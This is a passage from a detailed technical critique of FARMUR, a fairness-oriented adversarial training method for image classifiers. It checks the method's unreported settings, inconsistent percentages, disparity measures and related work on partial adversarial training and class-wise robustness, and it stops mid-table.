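The ratio is always the number of robust images divided by the number of vulnerable ones. With one vulnerable class it would be 9. With seven it would be 3/7, so each vulnerable image would count for less than half as much as a robust one. Images in the smaller group therefore get more weight, whether or not that group needs more protection.

The total weight on the images' losses also grows. Under TRADES, each image contributes 1/50,000 of its loss. In the example, retraining makes a vulnerable image count 2.5 times as much as before and a robust image 1.67 times as much. Mousavi and colleagues retrain with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, so the new loss roughly doubles the part of each update that comes from the clean loss.

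FARMUR changes the penalty on robust groups, the relative weight of vulnerable and robust groups, and the overall size of the updates. Mousavi and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Retraining a network with the new weights but keeping the penalty on every group would show how much of the result comes from the choice of loss.

### Settings missing from the paper

Mousavi and colleagues don't give the value of β, the most important setting. The public code page for TRADES, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, gives a suggested range of 1 to 10, so anyone repeating the FARMUR experiments would have to guess where in that range to start.

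Mousavi and colleagues also do not report the number of attack steps. At their step size of 0.007, the attack needs at least five steps to reach the radius of 0.031. Zhang and colleagues used ten on CIFAR-10. With one or two steps, the training attack would stay well inside the radius, and the network would learn to resist much smaller changes than the stated radius suggests. Mousavi and colleagues do not name the norm that limits the attack either, but it is probably ℓ∞, since the values match the usual settings for that norm.

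The same radius seems to apply to all three datasets. It is very small for MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues trained with radii of 0.1 and 0.3, three to ten times as large. The MNIST results therefore come from networks that received mild adversarial training.

The published algorithm loops over pairs of vulnerable and robust batches but does not specify how the program forms them. In the four-and-six example, a batch size of 64 gives 313 vulnerable batches and 469 robust ones. If each epoch ends when the vulnerable images run out, the network skips about a third of the robust images. If the program instead reuses the vulnerable images until the robust ones run out, the network sees each vulnerable image about 1.5 times per epoch. The program could also draw mixed batches, apply the right loss to each image and divide the total by the batch size, which would remove the hidden weighting.

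Separate batches could cause a further problem in ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. If the two batches pass through separately during training, the network normalises cats only against other vulnerable classes and cars only against other robust ones. At test time, however, it uses running averages that cover both groups. It is unknown whether this happened in the FARMUR experiments.

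The paper also doesn't state which groups were labeled vulnerable and which robust. Its overview diagram puts Black and Indian faces on the vulnerable side and White and Asian faces on the robust side, but the text doesn't confirm that this was the measured split, and there is no such diagram for CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The algorithm takes only the training set as input, so it presumably measures each group's robustness on images the network has already trained on, where robustness is usually higher than on new images. If that difference is larger for some groups than for others, test images could give different labels.

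Such details can matter as much as the method. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind about twenty adversarial training papers and found them highly inconsistent, even among papers using the same network architecture. They then varied the settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. Slightly changing the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. The settings in the original TRADES code differed from those in a later paper on PGD training in only a few such details, yet robust accuracy differed by about five points. Mousavi and colleagues do not report a weight decay value or any schedule for lowering the learning rate.

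The training schedule is particularly important here because FARMUR changes the loss at epoch 100. Pang and colleagues note that the original TRADES code lowers the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops one epoch later, to avoid robust overfitting (a fall in robust accuracy on test data while robust accuracy on training data still rises). The FARMUR baseline runs for 120 epochs. If it had begun to overfit, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of any method that changed the training in the last 20 epochs.

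### The published results

Mousavi and colleagues tested LeNet-5 and AlexNet on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For UTKFace, they used a network from earlier work by Nanda and colleagues. The table gives their full results. "Robustness" is the mean group score, in units of distance to the decision boundary. "Variance" is the variance of the group scores, and a lower value means the scores are more even.

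| Network and dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | TRADES | FARMUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Clean accuracy | 99.08% | 98.74% | 98.91% |
| | Robustness | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | Variance | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | Clean accuracy | 99.30% | 99.41% | 99.38% |
| | Robustness | 1.47 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| | Variance | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 93.77% | 93.58% | 90.98% |
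| | Robustness | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| | Variance | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| UTKFace network | Clean accuracy | 66.70% | 65.60% | 65.66% |
| | Robustness | 0.33 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| | Variance | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.059 |

In all four cases, TRADES raises both the mean and the variance of the group scores, and FARMUR then lowers the variance while reducing the mean only slightly. The mean drops by 0.5% for AlexNet, 1.6% for LeNet-5, 2.2% for UTKFace and 6% for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the FARMUR networks have a lower variance than even the ordinary networks. Their variance remains roughly four times that of the ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and eight times on UTKFace.

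Clean accuracy shows little of the hoped-for gain. It rises by 0.17 points for LeNet-5 and 0.06 for UTKFace, but falls by 0.03 for AlexNet and 2.6 for CIFAR-10.

### Percentages that don't follow from the table

In their abstract, Mousavi and colleagues report that FARMUR improves fairness in robustness on UTKFace by 19.18% and reduces robustness by only 2.22%. Both figures follow from the table, apart from a small rounding difference in the second. The variance of the scores falls from 0.073 to 0.059, a reduction of 19.18%, and the mean falls from 1.34 to 1.31. Because variance is a squared quantity, the standard deviation, which measures the spread in ordinary units of distance, falls by a smaller 10%, from 0.270 to 0.243.

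They also state improvements for AlexNet and CIFAR-10, and these do not match. The third column here is calculated from the published variances:

| Network and dataset | Variance, TRADES to FARMUR | Reduction calculated from the table | Reduction stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.019 to 0.009 | 53% | none |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 0.070 to 0.034 | 51% | 29.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 to 0.011 | 45% | 15.39% |
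| UTKFace network | 0.073 to 0.059 | 19% | 19.18% |

The 29.17% figure for AlexNet matches a drop from 0.048, the variance after ordinary training, to 0.034. Mousavi and colleagues seem to have compared FARMUR with the wrong column, which made their method look worse than it was.

The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to explain. A reduction of 15.39% would fit a fall from 0.013 to 0.011, but the table lists 0.02 for the TRADES network. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even if the true value were 0.015, the lowest that rounds to 0.02, the reduction would be at least 23%. In the same paragraph, Mousavi and colleagues report that adversarial training worsened fairness on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 6.67, which is 0.02 divided by 0.003. They therefore seem to have used two different values for the same variance, and either could be correct.

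The source of FARMUR's improvement on CIFAR-10 depends on the starting variance. If every distance shrank by the same proportion, a fall in the mean from 0.48 to 0.45 would by itself lower the variance by 12%. With a starting variance of 0.013, most of the improvement would come from this general loss of robustness and hardly any from a more even distribution. With 0.02, most of it would come from a more even distribution.

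### Disparity relative to the mean

Mousavi and colleagues conclude from the rise in variance that adversarial training makes robustness less fair. But part of that rise comes from the larger distances alone, so the table below gives the standard deviation divided by the mean. These ratios are calculated from the paper's published variances and robustness values and do not appear in the paper itself.

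| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | TRADES | FARMUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| UTKFace network | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

By this measure, adversarial training made robustness more even on UTKFace and on both MNIST networks, and FARMUR made it more even still. The reversal is clearest on UTKFace, where TRADES multiplied the mean distance by about four. If all groups had gained in proportion, the variance would have risen by a factor of about sixteen. It rose by a factor of ten, so the weaker groups must have gained proportionally more than the stronger ones.

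The CIFAR-10 figures are too coarse to tell. A variance printed as 0.003 could be between 0.0025 and 0.0035, and one printed as 0.02 could be between 0.015 and 0.025. The ratio could therefore be between 0.27 and 0.34 for ordinary training and between 0.25 and 0.33 for TRADES. If the TRADES variance was really 0.013, the ratio was 0.24, and FARMUR lowered it by less than 0.01.

So whether adversarial training worsens fairness in these experiments depends on the measure. The absolute gap matters to someone who faces an attacker with a fixed budget, and TRADES widened it. On UTKFace, the standard deviation between races rose from 0.08 to 0.27. But the ordinary network had a small gap only because every race was close to the boundary. FARMUR's effect depends less on the measure, since it lowers both the variance and the ratio in every row. On UTKFace, however, it improves the variance by 19%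 but the ratio by only 8%.

### The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks

Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points. In the FARMUR experiments, it lowered the TRADES network's clean accuracy by 0.19 points, to 93.58%.

The clean accuracies reported for comparable networks are all much lower. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using the same radius, step size and learning rate. Their highest clean accuracy was 91.3%, at β = 0.1. Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture on PGD examples and reached between 80.1% and 83.4% when they varied the batch size and learning rate. Their highest figures, around 86.6%, came from a version that used fewer attack steps early in training. That version was almost as accurate as the standard one against a ten-step PGD attack, but about two points less accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger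 combination of four attacks.

Possible explanations are a β below 0.1, very few attack steps (a single step of 0.007 covers less than a quarter of the radius), or a mistake in the table. Mousavi and colleagues probably did not measure accuracy on the training images, because an ordinary ResNet-18 usually gets nearly all of those right after 120 epochs, and theirs scored 93.77%. Some adversarial training clearly took place, since the mean distance to the boundary rose from 0.18 to 0.48. But if β was tiny or the attack weak, the baseline was a much milder defence than TRADES usually provides, and the results may not carry over to a network trained at the usual strength.

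The fall in accuracy from 93.58% to 90.98% under FARMUR is also surprising, because removing the penalty from the robust classes should free the network to classify their unmodified images better. The larger updates described above might have disturbed a network that had already converged, and separately normalised batches could have had a similar effect. A breakdown by class would help narrow down the cause, since a drop confined to the vulnerable classes would point to their increased weight, but Mousavi and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

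The extra mistakes also account for part of the lost robustness, because a misclassified image counts as distance zero. If the robustness and accuracy figures come from the same images, dividing robustness by accuracy gives the mean distance of the correctly classified images, which falls from about 0.51 to 0.49. A little over half of the loss in the CIFAR-10 score therefore comes from shorter distances, and the rest from the extra mistakes.

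Errors affect the scores even more on UTKFace, where about a third of the images are misclassified and count as zero. The correctly classified faces lie at a mean distance of roughly 2 from the boundary. If accuracy were ten points lower for one race than for another, the two groups' scores would differ by about 0.2 even if their correctly classified faces were equally far from the boundary. The standard deviation between races is only 0.24 to 0.27, so much of the apparent difference in robustness could be a difference in accuracy. The table does not include clean accuracy by race, which would settle this.

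### What happened to the weakest group

Mousavi and colleagues plot every group's curve but do not publish the scores of individual groups. The mean and the variance put only loose limits on the lowest score. With n groups, mean m and standard deviation s, it must satisfy

$$m - s\sqrt{n-1} \;\le\; \text{lowest score} \;\le\; m - \frac{s}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The score is lowest when one group is far behind and highest when one is far ahead, with the other groups equal in both cases. For the four UTKFace races in the overview diagram, the lowest score is between 0.87 and 1.18 for the TRADES network and between 0.89 and 1.17 for FARMUR. These ranges are almost identical, so the least protected race could have gained, lost or stayed the same.

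With four groups, a fall of 0.03 in the mean is a fall of 0.12 in the total, so the robust races must have lost at least 0.12 more than the vulnerable races gained. This would be a reasonable exchange if the weakest race gained a good deal, but a poor one if the scores converged mainly because the strongest race lost protection.

### Attacks, repeated runs and rival methods

The experiments did not include a test of accuracy under attack. This accuracy can't be calculated from the distance scores, so the images would have to be attacked to measure it. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every pixel by 0.031 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The mean distance to the boundary in the TRADES network was 0.48, less than a third of that. An attack with this ℓ∞ limit might still fail on many images, because the shortest route to the boundary usually concentrates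 the change in certain pixels, which the limit forbids.

Measuring with DeepFool alone is risky on networks trained with TRADES. Zhang and colleagues released one such network for CIFAR-10, a wide network with 84.9% clean accuracy, and kept a public ranking of attacks against it, which includes these results:

| Attack on the released TRADES network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool (ℓ∞ version) | 61.4% |
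| PGD, 20 steps | 56.6% |
| AutoAttack | 53.1% |
| Strongest attack submitted | 52.9% |

DeepFool missed successful changes for about eight images in every hundred that AutoAttack could alter within the same limit. FARMUR uses the ℓ2 version to estimate distances, so its error may differ in size but is probably in the same direction. Because Mousavi and colleagues use DeepFool both to label the groups and to evaluate the result, an error that favours certain groups would go unnoticed at both stages. Testing each group with AutoAttack would provide an independent check.

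They also report a single number for each measurement, without error bars or a count of runs. Zhang and colleagues gave a margin of error for every value of β in their CIFAR-10 experiments. At β = 0.1, it was 1.2 points on a robust accuracy of 26.5%. Differences between runs could matter even more for FARMUR, because a variance across four races or ten classes can change noticeably when one group's score changes. Chance seems unlikely to explain the halved variance on MNIST, particularly as it occurs in two architectures. The 19% reduction on UTKFace is less certain, and so is the CIFAR-10 result while its starting value is in doubt.

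Mousavi and colleagues compare FARMUR only with ordinary training and TRADES. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had published Fair Robust Learning, which adjusts loss weights and attack margins by class. Mousavi and colleagues cite that paper as evidence of the disparity but do not test its method. They also leave out simpler controls, such as TRADES with a smaller β for every group, or the clean loss on groups chosen at random. A smaller β would tend to reduce all the distances and therefore their variance, so FARMUR needs to outperform that control to justify measuring the groups.

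### Replication

As of October 2026, there are no known independent replications of FARMUR or comparisons with it by later researchers, and its authors do not appear to have released code. The software for *Sy-FAR*, a more recent method for making robustness fairer, includes two other fairness methods as baselines but not FARMUR.

*[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning* independently tested Fair Robust Learning with a different model and different datasets. Increasing the attack margin for poorly performing classes reduced the differences between classes, as Xu and colleagues had found, but did not make the weakest classes more robust. A smaller gap between groups can therefore leave the worst-off group no better protected. FARMUR's published figures cannot rule this out, but because the two methods differ, the test is not evidence that FARMUR has the same problem.

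## How training on one group changes the robustness of another

In its last 20 epochs, FARMUR attacks only the vulnerable groups. This can make a network fairer with few drawbacks only if the robust groups stay robust without attacks and the vulnerable groups benefit from the change. Both conditions depend on how groups that share a network affect one another. Other researchers have studied this more directly than Mousavi and colleagues did.

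### Attacking only part of the training data

Adversarial training might give a network a general resistance to small changes, or it might have to build that resistance class by class. To find out, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, divided the training images into two sets, A and B. They trained on both but attacked only the images in A, a design they call subset adversarial training:

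$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[w_A\,\mathbf{1}_{x\in A}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \;+\; w_B\,\mathbf{1}_{x\in B}\,L(f_\theta(x),y)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝟏 equals 1 if the image is in the named set and 0 otherwise, and both weights are 1 by default. FARMUR splits the data the same way, but it uses TRADES on the attacked images and starts from an already robust network, whereas Losch and colleagues trained from scratch.

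In their first experiment, A was a single CIFAR-10 class and B the other nine. They trained ten networks, one for each choice of A, against seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and tested them with AutoAttack. Training on A also made the classes in B more robust. Their average robust accuracy ranged from 17.1% when A was "car" to 37.8% when A was "cat", compared with practically zero for a network with no adversarial training.

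The table is compiled from their class-by-class results. The last column gives each class's lowest and highest robust accuracy across the nine networks trained with attacks on one of the other classes.

| Class | Attacks on all classes | Attacks on this class only | Attacks on one other class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 77% | 89% | 27–41% |
| Car | 85% | 94% | 35–62% |
| Bird | 53% | 80% | 9–28% |
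| Cat | 41% | 50% | 3–12% |
| Deer | 60% | 84% | 6–16% |
| Dog | 53% | 61% | 9–25% |
| Frog | 77% | 93% | 8–30% |
| Horse | 79% | 89% | 32–50% |
| Ship | 81% | 92% | 24–41% |
| Truck | 81% | 92% | 35–56% |

Easy classes gain the most robustness from training attacks on other classes, and attacks on hard classes produce the largest gains. Attacks on cats, dogs, birds or deer brought the average robustness of the other nine classes to between 34% and 38%, compared with 17% to 26% for attacks on a vehicle class. This favors FARMUR, which keeps attacking the hard classes and relies on the easy ones staying robust without attacks. But the transfer is far from complete, since the nine classes that reached 37.8% through attacks on cats average about 72% when every class is attacked in training.

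The table also shows that classes compete for robustness. Every class is more robust when training attacks it alone than when training attacks all ten, by 8 points for dogs and 27 for birds. This is probably because the network can then move every boundary away from the attacked class without having to keep the classes on the other side robust. Cars and trucks seem to compete. Trucks reached 53% when training attacked only cats but 35%, their lowest figure, when it attacked only cars, and cars did worst when training attacked only trucks. Cats and dogs do not fit this pattern, since dogs gained more from attacks on cats than from attacks on any other class.

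Adversarial training can give the original classes some robustness even when the attacked images come from outside those classes. Losch and colleagues added 2,500 rodent images from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 as an eleventh class and attacked only those images during training. The ten original classes reached a robust accuracy of 33.3%.

Transfer is weaker at larger radii. When only cats were attacked during training, the other classes reached 58.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 37.8% at 0.5 and 12.0% at 1.0. Some of this drop would occur in any network because a larger radius makes the attack stronger. But FARMUR's attack allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.7, so its robust classes may benefit less than the table suggests. Losch and colleagues did use the ℓ∞ norm when they split the data by image instead of by class. In that experiment, attacking only the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 left the network with zero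 robust accuracy, while attacking the easiest tenth or a random tenth did not.

### The split closest to FARMUR's

Losch and colleagues then attacked the two, four, six and eight hardest classes of CIFAR-10, measuring difficulty by how widely an ordinary network spreads its confidence over the classes. The four hardest were cat, dog, bird and deer, the same four that have below-average robust accuracy in the table above. Two years before FARMUR, Tian and colleagues had defined a vulnerable class as one with below-average robust accuracy, and the same four classes meet that definition in their TRADES network. The four-class experiment is therefore close to what FARMUR would do on CIFAR-10, if distance to the boundary identifies the same vulnerable classes as robust accuracy does.

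When fewer than eight classes were attacked, choosing the hardest ones produced higher overall robust accuracy than choosing the same number at random. At eight, the two methods did equally well. On CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, random classes did about as well as the hardest ones. FARMUR's measurement step might therefore add little to the overall result when there are many groups, which is another reason to compare it with choosing groups at random.

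In another run, Losch and colleagues applied TRADES to cats and the clean loss to every other class, as FARMUR would if cats were its only vulnerable group. The first row below is for a network trained with the TRADES penalty on every class.

| Penalty | β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, all classes | Robust accuracy, cats | Robust accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class | 6 | 88.6% | 69.0% | not given | not given |
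| Cats only | 1 | 92.4% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 32.0% |
| Cats only | 6 | 85.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% | 42.1% |
| Cats only | 12 | 81.0% | 46.4% | 78.2% | 42.9% |

At β = 6 and above, cats are far more robust than the average of the other classes, so the scheme has replaced one disparity with another. FARMUR could do the same if it ran for long enough, because it labels the groups only once and never checks whether a vulnerable group has become more robust than the rest.

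Clean accuracy is also lower when the penalty applies only to cats (85.9%) than when the same penalty applies to every class (88.6%). This is surprising, because the other nine classes no longer have to give up accuracy for robustness. Penalizing only cats may push the decision boundary so far from the cat images that the model classifies some unmodified pictures of other animals as cats. This could help explain why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell under FARMUR, though Losch and colleagues do not report where the extra errors occurred.

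FARMUR's hidden weighting corresponds to a ratio of |B|/|A| between the weights on A and B, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of images in each set. Losch and colleagues also tested this ratio on CIFAR-100, along with equal weights and a setting that gave A two to ten times as much weight as this ratio does. They judged the result mainly by freezing the network's features, training a new final classifier for CIFAR-10 on top of them, and measuring its robust accuracy. With ten attacked classes, moving from equal weights to |B|/|A| raised that accuracy from 8% to 30%.

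The heaviest weighting of A transferred best to CIFAR-10 and made the classes in A more robust, but it left the CIFAR-100 classes in B with low robust and clean accuracy. For FARMUR, B is the set of robust groups, so extra weight on the vulnerable groups would lower accuracy on the robust ones. When B was small, the |B|/|A| ratio gave the attacked images little weight, so robustness on A fell.

### Attacking only the most fragile images

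*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (Gupta and Narayan, 2023) attacks only part of the training data to save time. It selects images whose predicted class changes after adding random noise of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale to every pixel, or after drawing a few random grid lines across the image. These images make up 30–40% of the training set, and the selection is repeated every four epochs. One update in three is adversarial and uses only the selected images, while the other two are ordinary updates on the full dataset.

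In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) choose a quarter of each batch to attack. Their better method favours images with a small margin, where the correct class scores only slightly above the highest-scoring wrong class. The training loss is the average loss over the attacked images plus a weighted clean loss over the whole batch.

| Study and dataset | Robust accuracy, attacks on all images | Robust accuracy, attacks on selected images | Training time |
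|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Narayan, MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% | 37.9 to 10.8 minutes |
| Gupta and Narayan, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 85.5% | 49.7 to 25.1 hours |
| Gupta and Narayan, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 83.5% | 81.8% | 64.1 to 53.5 hours |
| Ye and colleagues, MNIST | 91.1% | 91.3% | not given |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 38.0% | 40.3% | 256 to 199 minutes |

Gupta and Narayan trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples and report no test of them against PGD. Networks trained this way can fail badly against attacks with more steps, so the results in the first two rows may be weak evidence of real robustness.

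The evidence from Ye and colleagues is better but has gaps. They describe their time saving on CIFAR-10 as nearly twofold, but the times they report show a saving of 22%. They say they test with AutoAttack but report results only for 40-step PGD. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept a robust accuracy of 11.6% under that attack, whereas the ordinary networks of Xu and colleagues had none, which suggests that the attack was weaker than it should have been.

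The two selection studies also reached different results for random selection. Ye and colleagues found that attacking a random quarter of each batch gave a robust accuracy of 30.2%, ten points below the margin method. Losch and colleagues found random images about as useful as the hardest ones on all three of their datasets. Their image-level result is the more reliable measure of how well partial attacks work, because it comes from AutoAttack. Attacking the hardest half of CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 66.3%, against 69.0% for attacking every image.

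The methods of Gupta and Narayan and of Ye and colleagues both keep reselecting which images to attack during training, so an image left out now may be attacked later. FARMUR doesn't attack images in its robust groups for 20 epochs. The time savings from the first two methods therefore show that a network can be trained with fewer attacks, but not that a whole class can go without them.

### How fast robustness fades without attacks

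FARMUR's robust groups start retraining with the robustness gained from 100 epochs of TRADES. How much of it remains after training on clean images alone depends on which layers are retrained. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, reset its last layers and retrained only those on clean images. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose slightly when they retrained the final block of layers, but dropped suddenly as they included more blocks. They concluded that robustness lies mainly in the features computed before the final layers. FARMUR retrains every layer, so those features can change.

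In a harsher test, Shafahi and colleagues transferred an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 using only unmodified images. With its features frozen, the network had a clean accuracy of 72.1% and a robust accuracy of 17.7%. After 10,000 updates to all its weights, clean accuracy was 89.1% and robust accuracy was 0.6%. At their batch size of 128, those updates equal about 26 epochs on CIFAR-10, not many more than FARMUR's 20.

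Further training preserved robustness much better when the dataset stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues continued training a robust CIFAR-10 network on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, with a small penalty for moving its features away from their original values. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.2%, while robust accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 45.3%. The penalty was probably not the main reason, since a penalty a hundred times as strong had preserved a robust accuracy of only 4.7% in the move from CIFAR-100. Training changes a network little if it already classifies its training images well, but the network has to change to learn a new set of classes.

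FARMUR's resemblance to the same-dataset experiment is encouraging, but its learning rate of 0.1 is at least ten times as high as that experiment's, so its weights could move much further. Penalizing feature changes would help safeguard the robust groups and take little compute, because it requires no attacks.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured robustness every 50 updates during early training on unmodified images. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near update 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Robustness can therefore change direction within a few hundred updates. With four vulnerable and six robust classes, one FARMUR epoch has more than 300 updates, so a measurement at the end of each epoch could miss such a reversal. The Caltech-256 figures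 do not show how fast trained robustness fades, because the networks had no adversarial training beforehand and the attacks had a radius of only 1 on the 0–255 scale.

Robust overfitting makes any such loss of robustness harder to interpret. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a substantial share of test images lose robustness between the network's most robust checkpoint and the end of adversarial training, even though the network still classifies the unmodified versions correctly. Stopping the attacks could produce the same pattern, so if FARMUR's robust groups become easier to fool over the last 20 epochs, some of that loss might have occurred under TRADES as well.

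### Competition between cats and dogs

The second condition is that the vulnerable groups gain from the change. Similar classes share a boundary, and moving it away from one class brings it closer to the other. Suppose a dog image and a cat image lie on opposite sides of the boundary, the dog 0.7 from it and the cat 0.3. Shifting the boundary by 0.1 towards the dog changes these distances to 0.6 and 0.4. But the TRADES penalty on dogs pushes the boundary towards the cats.

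To look for this effect, Tian and colleagues first found 200 cat images that an adversarially trained network mistook for dogs when attacked. They then removed every dog picture from the training set, retrained the network and attacked the same cat images again. The attack now failed on 119 of the 200, so those images had been vulnerable only at their boundary with dogs, even though several class boundaries can lie within the attack radius.

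A classifier that has to recognise dogs can't drop the class, so Tian and colleagues reduced its influence on the decision boundary instead. They gave each class its own robustness weight in TRADES, keeping the weight at 6 for nine classes and lowering it for dogs. They tested the networks with a version of PGD that sharpens the model's confidences before computing the gradient, which makes the attack more effective against vulnerable classes.

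| β for dogs | Robust accuracy, cats | Robust accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.6% | 34.1% |

Cats, the weakest class, gained 7.4 points of robustness although their own loss function had not changed, while dogs lost 8.9. This left the two classes almost equally robust. Because dogs lost slightly more than cats gained, the trade made sense only because dogs had started out more robust. DAFA, a later method, uses this kind of similarity between classes to choose its training settings.

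FARMUR would not have made this exchange, because dogs are also below average, so they count as vulnerable and keep the full penalty. Under attack, the TRADES network of Tian and colleagues misclassified 738 of the 1,000 cat images in the test set. It classified 449 of them as dogs, deer or birds, which are also below average, and 289 as one of the six robust classes. Removing the penalty from the robust classes therefore addresses the smaller share of the cat errors. Almost half of the improvement would have to come from the 139 cats misclassified as frogs.

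### What the two effects predict for FARMUR

On CIFAR-10, the robust classes should lose only part of their robustness, and cars and trucks should lose less than frogs. When Losch and colleagues trained with attacks on only one of the four hardest classes, robust accuracy was 55–62% for cars and 52–56% for trucks, but only 26–30% for frogs, whichever class was attacked. Frogs would probably do better with attacks on all four classes together, and FARMUR also starts from a robust network. Even so, frogs start only just above average in robustness, so they could easily become a new vulnerable group. Cats should gain a little as frogs become less robust, and perhaps more from the extra weight that FARMUR happens to give vulnerable images when they are in the minority.

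The prediction for UTKFace is different because its groups are races, while the network predicts age. The network learns no boundary between races, so dropping the penalty for White faces does not directly make Black faces more robust. The vulnerable races also include people of many ages, so training on attacks against them strengthens the same age boundaries that the robust races depend on. The robust races should therefore keep more of their robustness than the robust classes of CIFAR-10, and the vulnerable races should gain less than the vulnerable classes. FARMUR's published results weakly support this prediction. Mean robustness and variance both fell less on UTKFace than on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 variance is in doubt.

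A proper check would start several runs from the same network after 100 epochs of TRADES and continue each for 20 more:

| Run | Loss on vulnerable groups | Loss on robust groups | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRADES | TRADES | equal |
| 2 | TRADES | TRADES | as in FARMUR |
| 3 (FARMUR) | TRADES | clean | as in FARMUR |
| 4 | clean | clean | as in FARMUR |

Any robustness lost in run 1 is robust overfitting, not an effect of FARMUR. Comparing the robust groups in runs 3 and 4 would show how much robustness they gain from training on attacks against the vulnerable groups. Comparing the vulnerable groups in runs 2 and 3 would show whether they gain robustness from removing the robust groups' penalty or only from the change in weights.

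The experimenters would need to measure clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy for every group in each run, including several times in the first epoch, and repeat each run with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, they should also record which wrong class the model assigns to each attacked image. If competition explains the gains, fewer cats should be misclassified as frogs in run 3 than in run 2, and more frogs as cats. If cats improve without that shift, the gains must have another explanation. If cats do no better in run 3 than in run 2, removing the penalty from the robust classes has made those classes less robust without helping the weakest one.

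## Setting attack strength, margins and loss weights by group

Unlike FARMUR, several methods use one loss formula for every group and change its settings by group. In the general objective, these settings are the loss weight w_g, the robustness weight β_g and the attack radius ε_g, which many papers call a margin. The groups in these methods are class labels. The simplest version, which *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) traces to Benz and colleagues, varies only the loss weight, depending on each class's robust accuracy. Among methods that also vary the attack, some attack vulnerable classes harder than other classes during training, and some attack them more gently.

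### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues wanted a network whose clean accuracy and robustness are both roughly equal across classes. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), splits the robust error of each class i into the same two parts as TRADES:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f,i) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,i) + R_{\mathrm{bndy}}(f,i)$$

R_nat is the clean error of the network f, and R_bndy is its boundary error, the share of images that f classifies correctly until an attack changes the prediction. A single weight on the robust error would apply to both parts, even if only one was high for a given class.

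FRL then minimises the overall robust error under two limits for every class:

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,i) - R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\mathrm{bndy}}(f,i) - R_{\mathrm{bndy}}(f) \le \tau_2$$

R_nat(f) and R_bndy(f) are the errors over all classes together, and τ₁ and τ₂ are tolerances, which Xu and colleagues set to 5 or 7 percentage points. A class slightly worse than average therefore gets no special treatment, whereas FARMUR would label it vulnerable.

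Training starts from a network that is already robust. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 training images per class, measure both errors on them, and update a multiplier φ for each limit:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{nat}}^i \leftarrow \phi_{\mathrm{nat}}^i + \alpha_1\big(R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,i) - R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) - \tau_1\big)$$

The multiplier for the boundary error follows the same rule with τ₂ and its own update rate α₂. Neither multiplier can fall below zero. The network then trains with these multipliers as extra weights on the two errors, and the cycle repeats. A class that stays over a limit gains weight each round, whereas FARMUR's labels never change.

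Xu and colleagues call this version Reweight. A second version, Remargin, changes the attack radius of a class in place of its boundary multiplier:

$$\varepsilon^i \leftarrow \varepsilon^i \exp\big(\alpha_2(R_{\mathrm{bndy}}(f,i) - \tau_2)\big)$$

No radius may exceed 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual value. The full method uses weights and radii together.

### One update with numbers

The example takes realistic starting values from the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues. It uses a tolerance of 5 points and their update rate of 0.05, and it treats the network's test errors as if they were validation errors.

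| | Cat | Automobile | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
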